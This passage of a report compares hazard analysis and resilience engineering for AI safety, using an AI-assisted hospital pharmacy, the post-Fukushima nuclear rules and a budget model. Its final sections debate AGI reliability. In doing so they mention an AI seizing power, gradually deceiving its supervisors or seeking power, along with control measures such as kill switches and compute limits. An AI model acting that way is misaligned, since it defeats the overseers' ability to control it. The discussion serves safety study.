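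Proponents of resilience engineering advise organisations to choose which events to study by how often they happen rather than how severe they are. This makes sense in a pharmacy, where small problems recur every day, but it is poor advice for a danger that could kill many people the first time it appears.

Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and propose combining them. They accept that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events, which are relatively simple. Safety-II is for the growing number of cases where those methods fail, mainly in *intractable* systems, which people only partly understand and which change before anyone can finish describing them. Hollnagel and colleagues consider aviation and manufacturing more tractable, with less need for people to adjust. Their case for Safety-II is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. A hospital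 fits their description of an intractable system well, especially if it uses an AI model that nobody fully understands and that the supplier keeps replacing.

### Saturation and brittle collapse

Hollnagel explains why people have to adapt. David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, developed a theory of how they run out of room to do so. Part of his work was to sort out what people mean by "resilience". Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, list the four senses he separates, which could look like this in the hospital:

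| Sense of "resilience" | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | The AI drafts are back the morning after a power cut |
| Robustness | Withstanding a wider range of disturbances that designers planned for | A second server takes over when the first one fails |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to handle a surprise beyond the system's normal limits | After a train crash, pharmacists from the clinics help with emergency orders while routine work waits |
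| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt over the years as conditions change | Pharmacists keep the skill and authority to change how they work as one AI model replaces another |

A measure that improves resilience in one sense may not improve it in another. A second server protects a hospital if the first breaks down, but not if both run the same faulty update. Moerman and colleagues cite earlier research that found that making systems robust to expected stresses can leave them fragile to unexpected ones.

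Woods's theory of graceful extensibility assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. Every system can therefore handle only a limited range of events, and sooner or later something falls outside that range. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods calls a system *brittle* if its performance then drops sharply or collapses. A system with graceful extensibility keeps going by bringing in new resources or changing its priorities.

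From these assumptions Woods derives ten propositions, which fall into three groups:

- Propositions 1 to 3 are about how a unit, such as the pharmacy, keeps enough spare capacity for whatever comes next.
- Propositions 4 to 6 are about networks of units. When one unit is running out of capacity, its neighbours can give it more room to act or leave it with less.
- Propositions 7 to 10 are about limited perspective. Each unit sees only part of the situation and can misjudge how much it is able to handle.

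Woods calls his general claims about how adaptive systems behave "proto-theorems" and says they need more testing. They are not proven mathematical results.

The theory's key idea is *saturation*. A unit is saturated when current demands use up all its capacity to respond. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist can check 60 orders an hour and usually receives 50. One winter afternoon, 90 start arriving every hour, so the backlog grows by 30 orders an hour. After four hours, 120 orders are waiting, and if the pharmacist takes them in turn, a new order waits two hours. That delay could be fatal for a patient with sepsis who needs an antibiotic.

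The later help arrives, the longer the backlog takes to clear. A second pharmacist working at the same speed raises the capacity to 120 orders an hour, 30 more than are arriving. If the second pharmacist starts after two hours, the backlog takes two more hours to clear, and if they start after four, it takes four more. Giving the pharmacist authority to postpone work can sometimes replace extra staff. Suppose 40 of the 90 orders arriving each hour are routine and the pharmacist may put them off until the evening. One person can check the remaining 50.

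Without help or the authority to defer orders, the pharmacist can keep up only by spending 40 seconds on each one instead of 60. The backlog stops growing, so a manager who watches only the queue will think the problem is over, although each order now gets less attention.

Woods therefore wants organisations to measure the *risk of saturation*, which compares a unit's remaining capacity with what it will need to meet current and coming demands. At 55 orders an hour, the pharmacist keeps up but could not handle a 10% rise, and a record of orders completed on time would not show this.

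Woods describes three ways adaptive systems break down. The first is running out of capacity as problems pile up, which is what happens to the pharmacist. The second is working at cross-purposes. If the wards hear about the long queue, each may start marking all its orders urgent, which makes sense for that ward but leaves the pharmacist unable to tell which orders really are urgent. The third is sticking to an outdated approach despite growing evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where an organisation under production pressure discounted signs that the system was well outside its limits.

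Moerman and colleagues tested the ten propositions on the failed introduction of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service in December 2012, years late. The operators withdrew every train less than six weeks later, after one lost a base plate because of ice. The researchers coded 430 items from reports, memos and videos, narrowed them to 176, and found that most of the patterns matched those the theory predicts. For example, the railways signed a contract that made the manufacturer responsible for both design and construction. They wanted to pass on the risk, but they also gave up much of their ability to monitor the work and spot problems early.

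This is weak support for the theory, because Moerman and colleagues chose the case because adaptation had failed and knew the outcome when they looked for the patterns. A lecture abstract published by the IEEE Control Systems Society extends the theory to all adaptive systems at all scales, including biological ones. Such a broad claim is hard to refute, because after any collapse someone can say that the system lacked extensibility. The theory is easier to test where people can measure demand and capacity in advance, as they can in a pharmacy.

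### What an organisation should build

Hollnagel holds that a resilient organisation needs four abilities, which the hospital might develop as follows:

- **Respond.** Staff can stop the AI drafts and write orders by hand, and they know when to do so.
- **Monitor.** The pharmacy tracks how long each check takes as well as how many orders it completes.
- **Learn.** Pharmacists meet regularly to discuss drafts they corrected, including those that harmed nobody.
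- **Anticipate.** Before the supplier replaces the model, the pharmacy considers which of its habits might no longer be safe.

*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes what this means for the people who manage safety. Under *centralised control*, managers and safety staff decide in advance what is safe and press everyone to follow the plan. Under *guided adaptability*, they assume the plan is incomplete and help people depart from it safely. The paper summarises this as a move from "plan and conform" to "plan and revise".

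Guided adaptability requires spare capacity. Provan and colleagues propose that safety staff keep an inventory of specialists and equipment that the organisation can move at short notice, and that local units be able to call on them. They recognise that this is difficult because organisations tend to cut whatever looks idle. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that money spent on making things go right also improves everyday work, so it is not wasted if no accident happens. This is plausible for the pharmacists' regular meetings, but less so for a second pharmacist who spends most afternoons waiting for a rush.

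People close to the work also need authority to make decisions in real time without fear of punishment. Provan and colleagues use the term *sacrifice judgement* for a decision to give up some production to stay safe, such as deferring 40 routine orders. They want organisations to celebrate these decisions, even when a project finishes late and over budget because its team protected a safety margin. Giving workers the right to stop work may not be enough, because using it can conflict with their production targets.

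Staff also need practice handling surprise. Woods points to companies that run critical digital services and treat small failures as chances to learn, even during important periods of operation. Their engineers get better at recognising anomalies, coordinating with colleagues, keeping problems from spreading and deciding which functions to save. Afterwards they review the event without blaming anyone. They expect the next failure to be different, so they concentrate on skills that would help with any failure.

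Some adaptations are dangerous, and somebody has to decide which to allow. Provan and colleagues give this job to safety professionals who spend time with front-line staff. In the hospital, they would have to judge whether skimming repeat orders is a sensible use of time or could lead to an accident. Provan and colleagues accept that this is hard, since the evidence is less clear than it would be after an accident. They also say that guided adaptability builds on centralised control rather than replacing it. Their account of the new role is tentative and rests largely on their own reading of the theory, which does not settle whether such measures reduce accidents.

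Resilience engineers can use the idea of saturation to partly answer the objection that nobody can judge a protection without naming a hazard. The hospital can decide how many pharmacists to keep on call by estimating how fast orders might rise and how long help would take to arrive. If orders exceed capacity by 30 an hour and help takes an hour, 30 orders will be waiting when it comes. The calculation is the same whether the rise comes from an epidemic, a cyberattack or an AI model that drafts too many orders. But the managers still have to guess how large a rise to prepare for, and they can use this method only for dangers that create extra work. It would not help with an outdated blood test, for example, because that does not lengthen the queue.

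### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Hollnagel also developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find out how ordinary work might lead to harm. It is named after resonance, the effect by which small, well-timed pushes make a swing go high. Similarly, small variations in several activities can combine to produce a large effect. As Hollnagel and colleagues describe it, analysts identify a system's essential functions, work out how each might vary, and look at how the variations could combine. They then find ways to monitor the combinations so they can dampen harmful ones and strengthen useful ones.

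A *function* in FRAM is an activity, such as checking a draft order. Analysts describe each one by six aspects.

| Aspect | What it covers | For "check a draft order" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it works on | A draft from the AI model |
| Output | What the activity produces | An approved, changed or rejected order |
| Precondition | What must be true before the activity starts | The patient's record is available |
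| Resource | What the activity needs or uses up | The pharmacist's time and attention |
| Control | What guides or limits the activity | The hospital's rules on which drugs need a full check |
| Time | Deadlines and other limits on timing | The ward needs an antibiotic within the hour |

The aspects connect the functions. For example, the output of "write a draft" is the input of "check a draft order", and the output of "plan staffing" determines how much of the pharmacist's time is available. If one function produces its output late or imprecisely, analysts can follow the connections to see which other functions this affects.

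Suppose the wards send 70 orders an hour in winter instead of 50, and the pharmacist approves drafts more quickly to keep up. Nearly all the drafts are correct, so nothing bad happens and the pharmacist comes to trust the model more. In spring the number of orders falls, but the pharmacist keeps checking at the faster speed. Managers decide from the winter figures that one pharmacist can handle 70 orders an hour. Then, on a busy day, the laboratory returns a kidney test 40 minutes late. Before the result arrives, the pharmacist approves a dose that is too high for the patient. A pharmacist who was checking more slowly might have asked whether a test was still outstanding.

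Late tests and quick approvals are common in this hospital, and either one alone usually does no harm. An STPA study would probably have found the late test, since its analysts look for missing feedback. It could also have covered the pharmacist's trust in the model, as a belief within the pharmacist's process model. FRAM leads analysts more directly to how that trust grew, because they have to ask how each activity varies on ordinary days and how its results affect the others.

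The hospital could dampen the harmful combination by having the software show any test still in progress, and by planting wrong drafts for imaginary patients to see whether pharmacists catch them. If some pharmacists phone the ward before approving an unusual dose, the hospital could also strengthen that useful variation by giving all of them time to do it.

FRAM takes time because analysts have to watch how people really work, and there is little to watch in a system with no history. Analysts also have to choose which combinations to examine, because ten functions that can each be early, on time or late produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. FRAM is also done in advance, so analysts can leave out a function just as they can leave out a hazard. Researchers have nevertheless applied it to an AI coding agent.

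### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of Safety-II, helped start the field it came from by editing its founding book, *Resilience Engineering* (2006), with Hollnagel and Woods. In 2015, Hollnagel and colleagues listed STAMP, her accident model, among those based on the "causality credo", the belief that adverse outcomes happen because something goes wrong and that people can find and treat the causes.

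Leveson rejects the idea of a single root cause and says her approach does not assume linear chains of events. In a 2020 version of *Safety-III*, she in turn discusses FRAM under the heading of linear chain-of-events models and calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". Other resilience engineers are less hostile to her work, and Provan and colleagues recommend STAMP alongside FRAM.

One of Leveson's objections is that Hollnagel never properly defines "going right". She notes that the term covers patients enjoying their meals and a chemical plant meeting its daily quota. If the plant produced more chemicals but also released more pollution, more things would be going right, yet the plant would be no safer.

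Hollnagel and colleagues can answer that they count only "intended and acceptable outcomes". A plant that poisons its neighbours is not producing acceptable outcomes, however much it makes. But somebody then has to decide what is unacceptable, and Leveson's method begins with that decision, when stakeholders list the losses. The definition therefore holds, but only by making Safety-II depend on a step from hazard analysis.

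Leveson also sees no point in investigators studying how things usually go right. She argues that they already know why drivers normally stop in time and need to find out why a particular driver did not. Her argument is convincing for braking, but less so for work that managers have never watched. Suppose an investigator learns that the pharmacist skimmed the draft that led to a patient's death. If pharmacists skim nine drafts in ten without harm, skimming cannot be the whole explanation. To find out what else was different that day, the investigator has to know how pharmacists normally work.

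Leveson's most serious objection is that success makes people overconfident. She draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that people looking for efficiency drift towards the limits of safe behaviour. They do not know where the limits are until they cross them, and even then there may be no accident to warn them. If staff skip a step and nothing happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe.

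Resilience engineers share this worry. Hollnagel and colleagues warn against optimism and confirmation bias, and Woods treats reliance on outdated approaches as a basic cause of collapse. They could add that studying success includes examining how the work was done, as well as counting good outcomes. Despite 9,999 harmless orders, the pharmacy's records might show that checks now take 25 seconds instead of 60, or that nurses are catching errors that pharmacists used to catch. These figures can reveal a shrinking safety margin before anyone gets hurt. They don't help when a danger gives no early sign, so Leveson's objection still holds in those cases.

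Leveson also complains that Hollnagel tells organisations to anticipate problems without saying how, and that the Safety-II literature offers no method and ignores the standard tools that other industries use. She adds that nurses and doctors cannot be responsible for predicting failures, which she considers a job for specialists. This goes too far, since FRAM is meant for anticipating problems, and Provan and colleagues assign the work to safety professionals, who would build scenarios of future operations. But two of the methods they suggest, FRAM and STAMP, involve analysis in advance. In practice, resilience engineers who want to anticipate a particular danger do something close to hazard analysis.

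Finally, Leveson says that nobody works the way Safety-I describes. Hospitals sterilised instruments long before Hollnagel advised them to be proactive, and engineers keep people in automated systems because people can deal with the unexpected. In the 2020 version, she adds that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything.

The evidence on whether Safety-I describes real safety practice is mixed. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I reactive, but they include responses to risks identified in advance, so sterilising instruments would fit their description. They also say that clinicians usually combine Safety-I with Safety-II, and that Safety-I dominates mainly among managers and regulators. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60% said they did tasks such as checking compliance,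 writing procedures and investigating accidents, which looks a lot like Safety-I. But Leveson distinguishes workplace safety from the engineering of safe products, and accuses Hollnagel of confusing them. Safety-I may be a fair description of many workplace safety departments but a poor one of how engineers design aircraft.

Leveson wants resilience too, but thinks engineers have to design for it. Drawing on Rasmussen, Leveson gives three conditions: people must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to act on it, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were well trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, which cut off their information and their means of control.

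Woods (2019) likewise holds that responding to surprise requires investment beforehand. The two sides still disagree about how much designers can foresee. Leveson relies on designers to control the hazards and to give people the tools to handle the rest. Resilience engineers expect the design to have gaps that only the people doing the work will discover. Both would give the hospital's pharmacist the authority to defer routine orders and a screen that shows which orders are routine.

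## The case for using both, and how to divide the effort

Each side accepts part of the other's case, so the obvious compromise is to use both approaches. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this for AI, but they mostly don't say how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on decades of work on critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They consider hazard analysis one of the most important steps in building such a system, and one of the most likely to fail. According to them, the fault in modern aircraft accidents has been in safety requirements that failed to deal with some hazard, never in engineers' failure to meet those requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Advocates of either approach can cite this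 record, because it shows how much depends on finding the hazards and that experienced engineers in a heavily regulated industry still miss some.

Nobody can list every possible flood or fire, so engineers in some industries choose *design basis events*, the worst events they intend a system to withstand. For example, a sea wall designed to hold back the largest credible tsunami will also hold back smaller waves. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this approach may be harder to apply to AI because events can differ in so many respects.

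They therefore also want resilience to events beyond the design basis, which include both dangers that people knew about but dismissed and dangers that nobody knew about. Preparing for these events can make a system more expensive and worse at handling expected ones. If the hospital used AI models from two suppliers, a fault in one would be less likely to stop all the drafts, but the pharmacists would have to learn the typical mistakes of both.

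To plan for recovery, Bloomfield and Rushby use a model with four states: working normally, in error, safely stopped, and failed with a loss. Designers can add protections at each point. In the hospital, the supplier can test the AI model on difficult doses to reduce its errors, and the pharmacist can correct a wrong draft without interrupting the work. If wrong drafts keep coming, staff can switch the model off and write orders by hand. After an overdose, doctors can treat the patient and look for others who received the same dose. The right balance between these protections varies by system, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no formula for it.

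They apply the same thinking to decisions. Before managers approve a new AI model, they should ask how much harm it could do before anyone realised the approval was a mistake, and whether they could recover. A month's trial on one hospital ward limits that harm even if nobody knows what might go wrong.

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides the work by time. Developers use reliability engineering to prevent failures before deployment, and resilience engineering to recover from failures afterwards. This would be a poor schedule for spending, because some preparation for recovery has to happen before a failure, such as training hospital staff to write orders by hand. Mishra and colleagues recognise that early design affects later recovery. One of their examples is watermarking a model's output so that people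 can identify AI-generated content later.

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, proposes a more ambitious approach called "resistant and resilient AI". Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them. A small, fast model screens inputs and outputs for specific threats and passes doubtful cases to a larger, slower model that reasons about them. In a simulated "safety wind tunnel", an attacking program tries to make the system misbehave and a verifier judges the results. Developers then train the system further on these results and on problems from real use. If the system strays far outside its safe limits, it halts, redefines those limits and restarts from a newly verified version.

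Sun and colleagues argue that such a system could stay safe as it becomes more capable. They assume that developers can build a first version that meets the conditions for counting as safe, and that there is a way to update any such version so that the next one meets them too. It follows by induction that every later version meets them.

The proof is valid, but Sun and colleagues offer the second assumption only as a hypothesis, and it covers most of what a developer would want to know. M is also a defined set of conditions, so a system can satisfy all of them and still do harm through an unlisted hazard. The halt and restart are meant for such hazards, but they work only if something detects the danger.

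### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear regulators have already added general measures to a long-established system of hazard analysis. When setting a reactor's design basis, designers must consider the most severe floods and earthquakes on record for the area and add a margin for the limits of the data.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), issued after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, summarizes what happened. When the earthquake struck, the three operating reactors shut down automatically and emergency diesel generators started at all six units. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 metres high began to flood the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power, and Units 1 and 2 soon lost direct current too. Within about 70 hours, the operators had lost the ability to cool the fuel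 in three reactors.

The Commission ordered every US nuclear plant to prepare for a loss of power and normal cooling at all its reactors at once. Plants had to be able to keep the reactor core cool, the containment intact and the pools of spent fuel cool, in three phases:

1. At first, staff use equipment already installed at the plant.
2. They then bring in portable equipment and supplies stored on site.
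3. Finally, they obtain enough help from elsewhere to keep going indefinitely.

The industry calls its approach FLEX, and NEI Magazine describes it as providing multiple, diverse ways to supply power and water.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made these requirements permanent and explained the reasoning. Some members of the public had wanted the rule to address particular dangers, such as solar storms, cyberattacks on the electric grid and explosions in nearby gas lines. The regulators declined because the range of possible events is "unbounded". Instead, they told plant operators to assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries away its heat, and to plan a response that works whatever the cause. Staff have flexible guidelines instead of step-by-step procedures for many tasks,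 and several sets of portable equipment that they can use in different ways.

Plants can test these plans. Engineers first calculate how quickly staff must act at their plant. Staff then show they can meet the time limits, through timed drills in a control-room simulator or by walking through the work on site. For example, if the fuel would overheat after six hours without a pump, staff must be able to connect one before then.

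This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can judge a general measure without naming a hazard, because the regulators had to specify the damage and the functions to restore, but not the cause. The objection is still partly right. A reactor without cooling is a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense, so engineers can trace the portable pumps to a named hazard even though the pumps work for many causes. Reactors suit this method because three functions protect all the barriers that hold in the radioactive material.

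The testing also has limits. Industry guidance calls for a drill every eight years. One commenter wanted a drill at least every three years, arguing that skills would steadily decline over eight. The regulators kept the eight-year interval in the guidance. They removed a proposed drill requirement from the rule itself because they judged that it would not substantially improve safety. They also accepted that the plans could not handle every event, and gave a meteorite impact as an example.

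### A model for dividing the effort

A simple model can help a developer decide which safety work to fund next. Engineers often calculate risk by listing the ways an accident could happen, multiplying the probability of each by its consequences, and adding the results. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, write this as a sum over the scenarios the analysts have considered. In our model, that sum is the listed risk, K, and the risk from everything the analysts have missed is the unlisted risk, U. The total risk is K + U.

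Suppose the hospital can afford one more protection. A hazard-specific measure removes a share s of one listed hazard of size k. A general measure at the same price removes a share g of all risk. The specific measure is better when

s × k > g × (K + U).

Suppose the hospital has listed five hazards, each carrying 2 units of risk, so K = 10. A unit could be one serious injury every ten years. A software check would remove 80% of one hazard (s = 0.8), or 1.6 units. A round-the-clock team with authority to stop the AI drafts would remove 10% of all risk (g = 0.1). If the list were complete, the team would remove 1 unit, so the check would be the better choice. The team would match the check if unlisted hazards added 6 units (U = 6), because 10% of 16 is also 1.6. Unlisted hazards would then make up 37.5% of all risk.

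The result changes a great deal with g, as this table shows for the same hospital.

| Share of all risk the general measure removes (g) | Unlisted risk at which it matches the specific measure (U) | Unlisted risk as a share of all risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 69% |
| 8% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 6 | 37.5% |
| 16% | 0 | 0% |

If the team removes 16% of all risk, it is as good as the software check even when the list is complete. If it removes 5%, more than two-thirds of the risk must be unlisted before the team is the better choice. Two managers who agree about how much the analysis has missed could therefore still disagree about whether to choose the team, because one expects it to remove more risk.

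A general measure is also unlikely to work equally well against listed and unlisted hazards. Staff know the signs of a wrong-unit error and can stop the drafts quickly, but they may not notice a danger that nobody has described to them. If the team removes 10% of listed risk but only 5% of unlisted risk, it matches the software check at U = 12, twice the earlier figure. If it instead removes 20% of unlisted risk, perhaps because existing protections already deal with the easier part of the listed risk, U = 3 is enough.

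Real hazards differ in size, and a sensible hospital deals with the largest first, so each additional specific measure removes less risk than the one before. Suppose K is still 10 and U is still 6, but the five hazards measure 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units. Each specific measure again removes 80% of its hazard, and the team removes 10% of whatever risk is left when the hospital hires it.

| Purchase | Best specific measure removes | General measure would remove | Better choice |
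|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 | 1.6 | Specific |
| Second | 2.4 | 1.28 | Specific |
| Third | 1.2 | 1.04 | Specific |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.92 | General |

The hospital should buy protections against its three largest hazards and then hire the team. The team would remove 10% of the unlisted risk, or 0.6 units, no matter how many listed hazards the hospital had already dealt with. A specific measure against a hazard smaller than 0.75 units would remove less than 0.6 units, so the hospital should hire the team before buying any of those measures. This plan is close to Wildavsky's preference for limited prevention backed by resilience.

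General measures have diminishing returns too. A second team on call at the same hours would mostly respond to emergencies that the first could already handle.

If the measures differ in price, the hospital should compare the risk each removes per pound spent. In the original example with five equal hazards, a team that costs twice as much as the software check matches it per pound only at U = 22, the same value as if the team cost no more than the check but were half as effective. Round-the-clock staff are expensive, but the hospital may already employ people who could do the job after some training.

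The hospital should also subtract any new dangers a protection creates, such as delays to medicines when the team stops the drafts. In another example, from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then analyse that system for hazards of its own.

### Where the model can mislead

Nobody can observe U. Comparing several analyses of the same system suggests what each one missed, but not what they all missed. A manager can therefore assume whatever value supports the option they already prefer, such as U = 7 for the team or U = 5 for the software check. The threshold is more useful than either guess, because the managers can ask whether they believe that more than 37.5% of the hospital's risk is missing from its list, and what evidence would change their minds.

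Regulators face the same difficulty if they sort events by frequency, because analysts cannot estimate the frequency of an event they have not thought of. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, describes a proposed rule that would define both design basis events and events beyond the design basis by how often they are likely to begin. Events in another category, presumably the rarest, would receive "no regulatory treatment" unless an existing regulation requires plants to evaluate them. The Commission expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. Sorting by frequency may still direct effort towards the more likely accidents.

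U can also change. If the hospital's analysts discover a hazard of 2 units that was missing from their list, the total risk stays the same, but a specific measure can now remove 1.6 of those units. While the hazard was unlisted, the team would have removed only about 0.2. The hospital could therefore also spend money on further analysis and on giving staff time to investigate odd reports, which may reveal hazards the analysts missed.

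General measures may also fail together. Suppose the hospital has three ways to stop a dangerous order, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if a network fault disables all of them one time in 50, they fail together at least 20 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby think that using different kinds of backup improves reliability, but that engineers find it very hard to say by how much and cannot simply assume that failures are independent. At Fukushima, the generators started at all six units, but after the flood only one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 still worked.

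Measures called general also often rest on an unstated list of dangers. After the September 2001 attacks, US regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to explosions or fire. Those plans would have helped with many causes of damage, but their designers pictured an event affecting part of one reactor unit. Fukushima showed that a single event could disable several units.

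The newer rule has similar limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires plants to reasonably protect the portable equipment from natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. A larger flood could therefore destroy both the installed pumps and the portable ones meant to replace them. The regulators had proposed requiring plants to also account for updated flood and earthquake estimates, but they removed this requirement and left the matter to a separate review of individual plants. The commissioners approved the final rule three to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

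In the main scenario, plants may assume that their batteries still work, although Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima lost theirs early on. Several commenters objected to this assumption too. The regulators answered that plants also have backup plans for losing the batteries, such as sending staff to run pumps by hand and read instruments with portable meters.

The hospital's team depends on similar assumptions. It can stop a sudden run of bad drafts if someone notices them and the pharmacists can still write orders without help. Both assumptions may be false if the pharmacists are slowly losing skill. An AI company that plans to go back to last month's model assumes that the older model does not have the same fault. Drills built around imagined emergencies can miss these problems, so they may make g look higher than it is. Developers could reduce this error by writing down what each general measure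 assumes and running some drills in which the assumption is false.

The division of effort therefore depends on how large U is, how well general measures work against it, and whether people can reverse the harm. Reversibility matters because general measures mostly act after something has started to go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can recover secret information once it has leaked, and Sun and colleagues accept that one catastrophic failure of an advanced AI could be irreversible. In the hospital, stopping the drafts an hour after a fatal overdose may protect the next patient, but saving the first patient required a measure that acted before the nurse gave the drug.

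## The case that AI meets neither approach's conditions

Hazard analysis requires analysts to describe what a system should do and predict how it will behave. Resilience engineering requires people who notice trouble in time, components that don't work against them, and survivors who can learn and rebuild. Some writers doubt that the most capable AI will meet either set of conditions. If they are right, even the best division of a developer's safety budget between the two approaches could fail to make it safe.

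### What high-reliability engineering requires

Steven Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) that AI does not meet the conditions for hazard analysis. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects directly and says he is not really an expert.

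Byrnes says his colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do in every situation they cared about, such as output a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They also knew the conditions it would face, including temperature, vibration and deliberate attack, and they had models that predicted the whole device's performance from the tolerances of each component.

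Their tests checked their model of the device as well as the device itself. Suppose the model predicts that a bracket will shake most strongly at 80 vibrations a second, and the test shows 71. Even if the bracket survives easily, the engineers now know that their model leaves something out, and they can look for it. Such tests can reveal unlisted hazards, but only if the engineers start with a prediction precise enough for a test to contradict.

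The hospital cannot do this with its AI model. Testers might find that 99.2% of drafts are correct, but nobody could have calculated that figure from the model's weights. A result of 98.7% would not expose a mistake in anyone's understanding, because nobody had a theory that predicted either number.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company without human help. A bridge designer can specify that a bridge must stay up and sway no more than a set amount in a given wind. Nobody could have written such a specification for Jeff Bezos when he started Amazon in 1994, because he and his employees went on to invent the modern cloud computing business. An AI doing similar work would use methods nobody has thought of yet, in a world that may have changed a great deal, and would make decisions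 too quickly for people to check. More careful specification would not solve the problem, because the AI's value lies in doing what its owners could not have specified.

The argument is weaker for narrower jobs. Drugs have known dose ranges, so the hospital can specify much of what a good draft looks like. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering medical advice and requests for help with bioweapons, among other things. The conditions become harder to meet as developers give AI more open-ended work.

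Byrnes still calls this rigour the "bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. The Parker Solar Probe's engineers could test their sensor for heat and radiation, but its first trip into the sun's atmosphere had to succeed. Likewise, developers can test an AGI in safe settings, but it has to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize power permanently. Byrnes presumes the specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, but says he does not know how to write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or desire to do such engineering.

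OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, by contrast, says the company no longer expects AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment. If AI improves gradually, developers might learn from small mistakes along the way. Byrnes answers with an analogy to the old worry that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. The analogy is fair for a danger that appears only above some threshold, but many AI failures give warnings at lower levels of ability, and developers can learn from those.

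### Borrowing from other fields anyway

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, who wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. Achiam wanted developers to find hazards, rank them and make the analysis easy for others to follow. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. He later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment and has since left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

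*Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) collects more of Achiam's reasoning. Achiam expects companies to give AI systems power freely, because there is market demand for AI that makes complex decisions with little oversight. He therefore thinks general questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, are less useful than detailed work on particular decisions. Such work would include finding ways to stop an AI from making financial decisions that could wipe out a firm, or to limit the resources it uses to retrain itself.

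Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary safety practices are necessary and would improve on what AI companies do now, but he does not think they are enough. He objects that people who judge scenarios one at a time tend to assume everything else will turn out fine. In the safety-budget model above, this amounts to setting the unlisted risk, U, to zero.

Other commenters defended parts of the engineering approach. One argued that STPA does not require developers to specify everything the AI should do, only the outcomes they do not want and the states in which those outcomes could occur. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a state to prevent, whatever the machine is doing there. Another suggested using the law as a ready-made list of things an AI must not do.

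Byrnes had anticipated the point about prohibitions, arguing that a clever AI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI follows their spirit, one rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody yet has a deep enough understanding to be confident that the AI will obey.

This is a strong objection to relying on the AI to follow the rules, but under STPA something other than the AI can enforce them. The hospital's software can block a dose outside the safe range without anyone understanding why the model suggested it. In another comment, Anton Troynikov proposes limiting the computing power and electricity an AI can use, both of which engineers can measure. He also suggests a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts power to the data centre. Such devices are simple enough for ordinary reliability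 engineering. They work when an instrument can detect the forbidden state, as with a dose, or when a person knows to use the switch. No instrument detects when an AI is gradually misleading the managers who supervise it.

Another reply was that developers could make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, for example by getting a model to resist a certain kind of hack 99.99% of the time. This would help in the same way that car engineers' work helps without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car might work 99.99% of the time there but fail completely at high speed in cold rain. He is right that the figure would not carry over to new conditions. But the hospital uses its model in fairly steady conditions, and even reliability limited to those conditions would prevent real harm.

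Redundancy might also help, as another commenter suggested. A developer could require three copies of a model to approve each risky action. But the copies share the same weights, so an input that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the others.

### What a reliability engineer would look for

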